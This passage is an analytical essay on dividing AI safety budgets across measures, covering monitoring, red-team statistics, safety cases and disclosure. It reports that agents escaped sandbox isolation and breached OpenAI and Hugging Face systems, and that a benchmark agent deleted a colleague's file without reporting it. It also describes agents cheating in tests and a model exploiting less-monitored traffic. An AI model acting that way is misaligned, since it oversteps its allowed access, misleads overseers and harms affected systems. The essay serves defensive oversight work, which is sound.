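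Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved a stronger result for a defender that starts with no knowledge of its weaknesses. After each attack, the defender gradually moves money from unused attack routes to the ones the attacker has used. Over enough rounds, this makes attacks almost as unrewarding as the best fixed plan drawn up with complete knowledge would. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) also found an improvement in a simulation when the same total defense effort was shifted over time as conditions changed.

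Barth and colleagues' result requires that no single attack be catastrophic and that the defender can reallocate money freely. An AI developer can often meet both conditions for ordinary jailbreaks, since it can retrain a classifier after an incident. It can't meet the first condition for biological weapons, because a single attack could be catastrophic. Spending on data filtering doesn't meet the second, because the developer has to pay for it before pretraining.

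The right size for a reserve depends on how likely a new threat is. Suppose a fourth route might appear in the three-route example after the developer has spent its budget. Undefended, it would cause 60 units of loss, and each unit spent on it would remove about 10% of the remaining loss. If the developer holds back 20 of its 100 units, the lowest possible total loss from the original three routes rises from 14.9 to 19.7. If the new route appears, spending the reserve on it cuts its loss from 60 to 8.1. The reserve is therefore worth holding if the chance of such a threat is above about 9%, even if the money goes unused when no threat appears. If the developer can later spend unused money on the original routes, the threshold is lower.

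### Small trials

A trial allocation is a small amount spent on a measure to find out how well it works. Suppose an established measure prevents one unit of harm for each unit spent. A new one has a 30% chance of preventing three and a 70% chance of preventing nothing, so its expected return is 0.9. A developer with a budget of 100 who compared only these averages would spend it all on the established measure and prevent 100 units of harm.

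If the developer first spends 5 units on a conclusive trial, it can put the other 95 into whichever measure is better. This prevents 300 units if the new measure works and 95 if it doesn't, for an average of 156.5. The trial would be worth much less if the new measure took a year to show any effect, or if attackers adapted only after the developer had expanded the measure.

### Spreading the money too thinly

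Trials and diversification are both limited by the minimum amount a developer must spend on a measure for it to be useful. Suppose the new measure needs 20 units of set-up before it prevents any harm. A trial of 5 units would show no effect even if the measure works, so the developer would abandon it and prevent 95 units of harm, fewer than if it had never run the trial. A trial of 25 units would be large enough to show an effect if the measure works, and would raise the average harm prevented to 124.5 units.

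The same problem can make a whole portfolio ineffective. If five measures each need 20 units of set-up, a developer that divides 100 units equally among them spends the whole budget on set-up and gets no protection. If it divides the budget equally between only two, each has 30 units left after set-up. Spreading staff too thinly can cause the same problem even when there is enough money, since one specialist divided among five teams may be unable to finish anything.

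*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* gives another argument against uniform coverage. When protection against one attack carries over only partly to others, the paper recommends concentrating on high-risk clusters and on defenses that work against many attacks. A developer can then cover several attack routes with fewer projects. But relying on one general defense can leave all of those routes exposed if it fails.

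### Which rule suits which threat

Accidents, such as someone turning off a classifier by mistake or a customer's harmless fine-tuning weakening a model's safeguards, aren't aimed at the weakest defense. For these, a developer should aim for the best expected result and use the equal-return rule. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that a defender facing chance should concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread its resources to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matched the common practice of dividing resources proportionally.

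Opportunistic misuse comes from people who try a jailbreak they found online and give up if it fails. A developer can start with the budget split that has the best expected result, then move money toward blocking the routes people use, because there are many incidents to learn from and it can survive most of them. It should treat the misuse it observes as a minimum, since disguised attempts are harder to count.

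Against determined attackers, the developer should minimize the most they could gain from any route, including routes nobody has used yet. It shouldn't wait for an incident if the first one could be catastrophic. Most developers face both determined attackers and accidents. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, and Zhuang and Bier (2007) studied this combination for terrorism and natural hazards. Of the two splits in the three-route example, the level one is better if the chance of facing an attacker who picks the route exceeds about 50%. Otherwise, the developer should minimize the total expected loss across all three routes.

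The model's own misconduct could resemble either an accident or an attack. Misreading an instruction is like an accident, and the developer should monitor most closely where such mistakes would do the most harm. But a model that can tell which of its actions are monitored could misbehave only in the others, as an attacker would. Anthropic samples some internal traffic far less than the rest, which may be efficient against mistakes but would give such a model an obvious place to misbehave. Until a developer can rule out this behavior, it should apply the worst-case rule to its least monitored traffic by setting a minimum level of checking there before dividing the rest of the monitoring budget by expected return.

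## What evidence would justify an allocation

A developer that wants to change its split has to defend a claim of the form "move this much from measure A to measure B". The claim rests on five premises:

- The developer can measure the results of A and B in the same unit.
- It knows how much the last unit spent on each one achieves in the system people use.
- It has weights for the threats that A and B address.
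- It knows how A and B affect each other and the remaining safeguards.
- The effects last once attackers adapt.

### How strong the evidence is

No single unit covers every threat. Cost to breach works for users' attacks, but a model's own misconduct has no attacker. Severity ratings are a crude substitute. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 user reports of misbehaving AI agents by the damage done. It rates 1,373 as minor, 618 as significant, 121 as severe and nearly all the rest as negligible. The severe reports account for 62% of the harm if a significant incident is 10 times as bad as a minor one and a severe incident 100 times as bad, but only 35% if those weights are 5 and 20.

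The best evidence on marginal effects is for classifiers. Anthropic ran a classifier in the background on a month of real traffic, but the test measured its refusals, not how much harm the last unit of spending prevented. For adversarial training and tamper resistance, most measurements come from small open models.

Developers must set the weights for threats mostly by judgment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that all the company policies METR first studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. These thresholds specify when a threat needs stronger safeguards, but not how much weight it should get relative to other threats.

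Researchers have shown convincingly that safeguards interact, but they have measured how much mainly on old or small models. The evidence on durability is also strong, and mostly discouraging, because adaptive attacks defeated most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. Nobody has published a record of one defense facing new attackers month after month. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security startup's public record of safety tests, lists 19 public attack competitions since September 2024. A series like this could provide the missing record if each competition included the same old model.

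Mistaken assumptions can reverse a conclusion about where to spend. Suppose tests suggest that the last unit spent on monitoring prevents 3 units of harm and the last unit spent on adversarial data prevents 1. If the monitor works only 60% as well in real use, the figure for monitoring falls to 1.8. If other safeguards would also have stopped half of what it catches, the figure falls to 0.9. The developer should then move money away from monitoring, unless the figure for adversarial data needs a similar correction.

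### Spending after an incident

Developers usually give simpler reasons for their spending, and the most persuasive is a recent incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal hacking evaluations on its agents with reduced safeguards to measure the full risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

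OpenAI had no monitor running on the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, put its largest run on hold and made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models.

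OpenAI cited both the breach and preliminary evidence about Astra's hacking abilities as reasons for the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that Astra might be able to find unknown software flaws and write attacks for them on its own.

One argument for spending after an incident is that a single event can be strong evidence that controls are weaker than the developer thought. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its controls have a 1% chance of failing each year, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 30%. Its expected chance of a breach is 3.9% a year. If a breach then happens, the probability of the worse case rises from 10% to 77% by Bayes' rule, and the expected chance of another breach the next year is 23%. A developer that had been 99.9% sure of its controls would raise its estimate only from 1.0% to 1.8%, but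 OpenAI had reason to distrust such confidence because it had just learned that it misjudged its model. The breach also exposed a route with no monitoring, where the first unit of spending usually does the most good.

The main argument against allocating the budget by past incidents is that an incident shows where protection failed, which may not be where more money would help most. In a hypothetical example, hacking evaluations use 2% of a developer's compute and other training with tools uses 30%. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute of whatever it covers, monitoring the evaluations takes 0.4% of all compute and monitoring the training takes 6%. A breach during an evaluation is good evidence for monitoring evaluations, but justifying the 6% requires evidence that models also misbehave in ordinary training.

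Later events gave OpenAI more reason to monitor broadly. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026) reports that in late September the company paused training of its newest model after further accounts of agents getting into sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly.

Incidents also shift money from preventing possible future catastrophes to addressing harms that have already happened. Developers can also respond hastily. Not For Private Gain (2026), which scrutinizes OpenAI's compliance with its restructuring agreements, says that OpenAI's nonprofit must answer for how the company handled a breach, including how quickly it resumed training and evaluation after only partial fixes.

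eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* objects to the cost, arguing that the monitor's 20% overhead will squeeze margins and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models. That is mainly an argument about the size of the budget, not about how to divide it.

The breach justified monitoring the kind of evaluation in which it happened. The case for monitoring everything else rests more on Astra's abilities and the later incidents. OpenAI could test part of that case by replaying the July transcripts through the new monitor, with and without its expensive later stages, and recording when each version raises an alarm. It would also need transcripts from other incidents, because the engineers built the monitor after the breach and knew what to look for.

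### Competitors' shares and round percentages

A competitor's budget share is weaker evidence than an incident. Anthropic's estimated 6% would be a good guide for another developer only if the two faced the same threats and Anthropic had worked out the right amount. An open developer that copied a closed rival's monitoring budget would be paying for monitoring that doesn't cover copies of its model running elsewhere. If five companies copy a sixth, the six matching figures reflect only one company's judgment.

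Round percentages, such as OpenAI's 20% pledge or the proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety, are easy for outsiders to check and can keep safety teams from losing chips to other projects. But they only set the size of the safety budget. Fixed shares for individual measures work badly when one measure can substitute for another.

### What the law requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most explicit wording on resources. In Commitment 8, companies agree to give the people responsible for managing systemic risks "appropriate" resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

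The Code doesn't specify how large a safety budget is appropriate or how to divide it. A company could cut monitoring to pay for red-teaming and still comply if it could defend the result as appropriate to its risks. The chapter is more helpful where signatories recognize the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work, because a developer needs those assessments to decide how to divide the budget.

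US state law is further from requiring developers to commit resources to safety. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the act sets no minimum for safety staff, compute or money. New York's RAISE Act also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a single document covering the models regulated by the California law and the EU's AI Act.

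The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for a federal law that would adopt the contents of recent and pending state laws, including those two and Illinois's SB 315, and override the states. If Congress copied California's requirements, federal law still would not require developers to spend a particular amount on safety. A legal duty is a good reason to pay for what the law requires, but it can't show that the rest of the money is well divided.

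### How many attempts a comparison needs

To compare two versions of a system, a developer attacks each one n times and counts the successes. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts needed per version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The costs below use Kapoor and colleagues' average of $1.84 per agent attempt.

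| Success rates to tell apart | Attempts per version | Expected successes | Cost for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 | $1,600 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 | $17,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 | $173,000 |

A developer needs to see roughly 70 successful attacks in total to detect a halving of the attack success rate, whatever the starting rate. Better safeguards make successful attacks rarer, so proving further improvements takes more attempts.

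The formula treats attempts as independent, which they rarely are. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model at least once, and together they recorded 157,308 breaks, an average of 133 each. People who find a method that works keep using it. If a test makes m attempts on each forbidden request, and results for the same request have a correlation of ρ, the developer has to multiply n by

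1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 attempts per request and a correlation of 0.1, the 4,700 attempts become about 13,500.

A test with no failures still leaves some doubt about the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 3 million clean trials.

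### Experiments on the split

The simplest experiment is to switch off one safeguard in a test copy and run the same attacks on the copy and the full system. The difference in success rates measures the safeguard's total effect, but a developer needs to know the effect of the last unit. Suppose x units of monitoring leave 100·exp(−0.2x)% of attacks succeeding, and the developer buys 20 units. Switching the monitor off would raise the success rate from 1.8% to 100%, an average of 4.9 percentage points per unit, but the last unit lowered the rate by only 0.4 points.

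The developer should therefore also test a copy with 19 units of monitoring. This is much harder, because telling 2.2% from 1.8% takes about 19,000 attempts per version. A larger cut, to 15 units, would need far fewer attempts but give a rougher estimate.

To measure how safeguards A and B interact, engineers need to test four copies of the system: one with neither safeguard, one with only A, one with only B, and one with both. If attacks succeed 40% of the time with neither, 20% with only A, 10% with only B, and 8% with both, then A lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points on its own but by only 2 when B is already in place. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many attack attempts as detecting an average effect of the same size.

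A developer can use red teams to compare whole splits of the safety budget. It builds one copy of the system with its current split and another with a rival split that costs the same, then gives red teams equal time and money to attack each. Because teams differ in skill, the number of teams matters more than the number of attempts. If the time a team takes to break a copy typically varies by a factor of 2.7 in either direction (a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm), the developer would need about 33 teams per copy to detect a split that doubles that time.

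If every team instead attacks both copies, in random order, and a team's two results correlate at 0.7, about 12 teams are enough. At 40 hours per copy and $100 an hour, the cost falls from $264,000 to $96,000. The order has to be random because teams may learn something from the first copy that helps with the second.

These experiments are impractical for the strongest safeguards. Red-teamers needed 1,736 hours to find one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's production classifiers. At that pace, finding 47 would take more than 80,000 hours. A developer would have to count less serious failures, or weaken both copies equally and hope that the ranking holds at full strength.

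A developer can measure a new monitor's effect in real use by introducing it in stages. Every few weeks, it turns the monitor on for another randomly chosen group of users, then compares the groups that have it with those still waiting. The comparison covers the same weeks, so a new wave of attacks affects both sides. OpenAI can't do this for Astra's tool use because it already monitors all of it, which leaves no unmonitored group for comparison.

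Attackers who move between groups can distort the result. Suppose two equal groups would each suffer 100 successful attacks a month without a monitor, and a monitor in one group blocks 40. If half of the blocked attackers succeed in the other group instead, the developer counts 60 successful attacks in the monitored group and 120 in the other, and concludes that the monitor halves successful attacks. If the monitor covered both groups, the reduction would be 40%.

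Comparing incident rates with safety spending across companies would provide weak evidence, even with good data. Companies may spend more because they face more danger, which would make safety spending look harmful. The sample would also be small, since METR counted only twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. With twelve data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and separating the effects of five measures would be even harder.

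Better monitoring also finds more incidents. If the true number falls from 100 to 50 while the share the monitor detects rises from 20% to 60%, recorded incidents go up from 20 to 30. A developer can correct for this by planting harmless test incidents. If the monitor catches 12 of 20, the estimated true total is 50, though with so few planted cases it could be from about 37 to 83.

### What a safety case would have to say

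A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, like those in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration.

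*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training. The documentation covers alignment training, sandboxes and monitoring. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm within a set time, the affected training pauses automatically.

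The requirements in 卜 don't include a budget or a number of staff, but some of them work only with enough people. Suppose alarms arrive at random, at an average of four an hour, each takes a responder about 20 minutes, and staff have to acknowledge each one within ten minutes. One responder could never keep up. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that some alarms take much longer than others.

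| Responders on duty | Alarms that wait more than ten minutes | Missed deadlines per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 37 |
| 3 | 8% | 8 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 1.3 |

With two responders, training would keep stopping, and managers would be tempted to relax the deadline or make the monitor less sensitive. A safety case that relies on a timely response should therefore include the number of people on duty, how many alarms they can handle, the compute reserved for the monitor, and the number of attempts used to calculate each failure rate. If another team takes some of those people or that compute, the argument no longer holds. The guidelines already require a plan for pausing training when a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, and a staffing cut could count as such a problem.

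Even a complete safety case justifies only minimum spending, because two quite different splits can both be safe enough. In a plan quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic promised to develop a similar "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. A developer could use its safety case to set a minimum for each measure, then divide the remaining money by expected return. Whoever writes the dissent report could help by arguing for the best rival split.

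OpenAI's guidelines call for ablation experiments to find out why a model seriously misbehaved. Engineers could use the same method before an incident to measure what each safeguard contributes.

### Why outcome data aren't enough

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, gives outsiders results from the same safety tests run on models from many companies, which they didn't have before. It covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

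| Model | Jailbreaks for chemical weapons | Jailbreaks for biological weapons | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The jailbreak figures are the chance that one attempt succeeds. The cheating figure is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these span 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

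A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has a 4% cheating rate. The gap between Astra and Sol could therefore come from a single scenario, and the gap between Astra and Neon from two. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, which a few unusual scenarios can't explain.

The tracker has no spending data, so it can't show what produced these results. OpenAI may have spent more than Google on preventing cheating, spent the same amount more effectively, or trained a model that is better at recognizing when it is being tested. Each explanation would lead another developer to a different decision.

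Outsiders also need spending and results from before and after a change in spending, because total spending doesn't show how much each extra unit achieved. Suppose developer X raises its spending on the problem from 40 units to 44 and its cheating rate falls from 1% to 0.9%. Developer Y goes from 10 units to 12 and its rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. X has the lower cheating rate in both years, but if spending caused both improvements, each extra unit reduced Y's rate by ten times as many percentage points as X's.

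### A disclosure that could settle the question

A developer that shifts part of its budget from one measure to another, for example from adversarial data to monitoring, could publish a record of the change.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Adversarial data | 50,000 chip-hours before, 40,000 after |
| Monitoring | 30,000 chip-hours before, 40,000 after |
| Staff moved to monitoring | 400 hours |
| Attacks that succeeded, out of 9,400 on each version | Old split 94, new split 47 |
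| Same test with new attacks three months later | Old split 150, new split 80 |
| Serious incidents found per 50 million tasks | 30 before, 30 after |
| Planted incidents caught | 60 of 100 before, 75 of 100 after |
| Assumed harm | $20,000 per successful attack, $500,000 per serious incident |

The developer has to keep a copy of the old version for the later test. Without it, outsiders would see only that the attack success rate under the new split had risen from 0.5% to 0.85%, and they might conclude that the change had failed. Under the old split the rate would have been 1.6%, so the new split still prevents almost half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

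The number of recorded incidents didn't change, but the planted incidents suggest that the true number fell from about 50 to 40. Those counts are too small to rule out chance, so the attack tests are the better evidence here. Readers who disagree with the assumed harms can substitute their own estimates and check whether moving the money still makes sense.

A single record covers one move by one company, and other changes made in the same quarter could affect the incident figures. Several records from different companies would show whether the result holds more widely. The tests needn't be expensive. The four attack tests in the example make 37,600 attempts, which would cost about $69,000 at $1.84 each, although using human attackers would add to the cost.

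Developers might object that attackers could use the figures to find poorly defended routes. Developers could delay publishing the spending and success counts by a few months and, in the meantime, let an outside auditor check the full records, including the attacks themselves.
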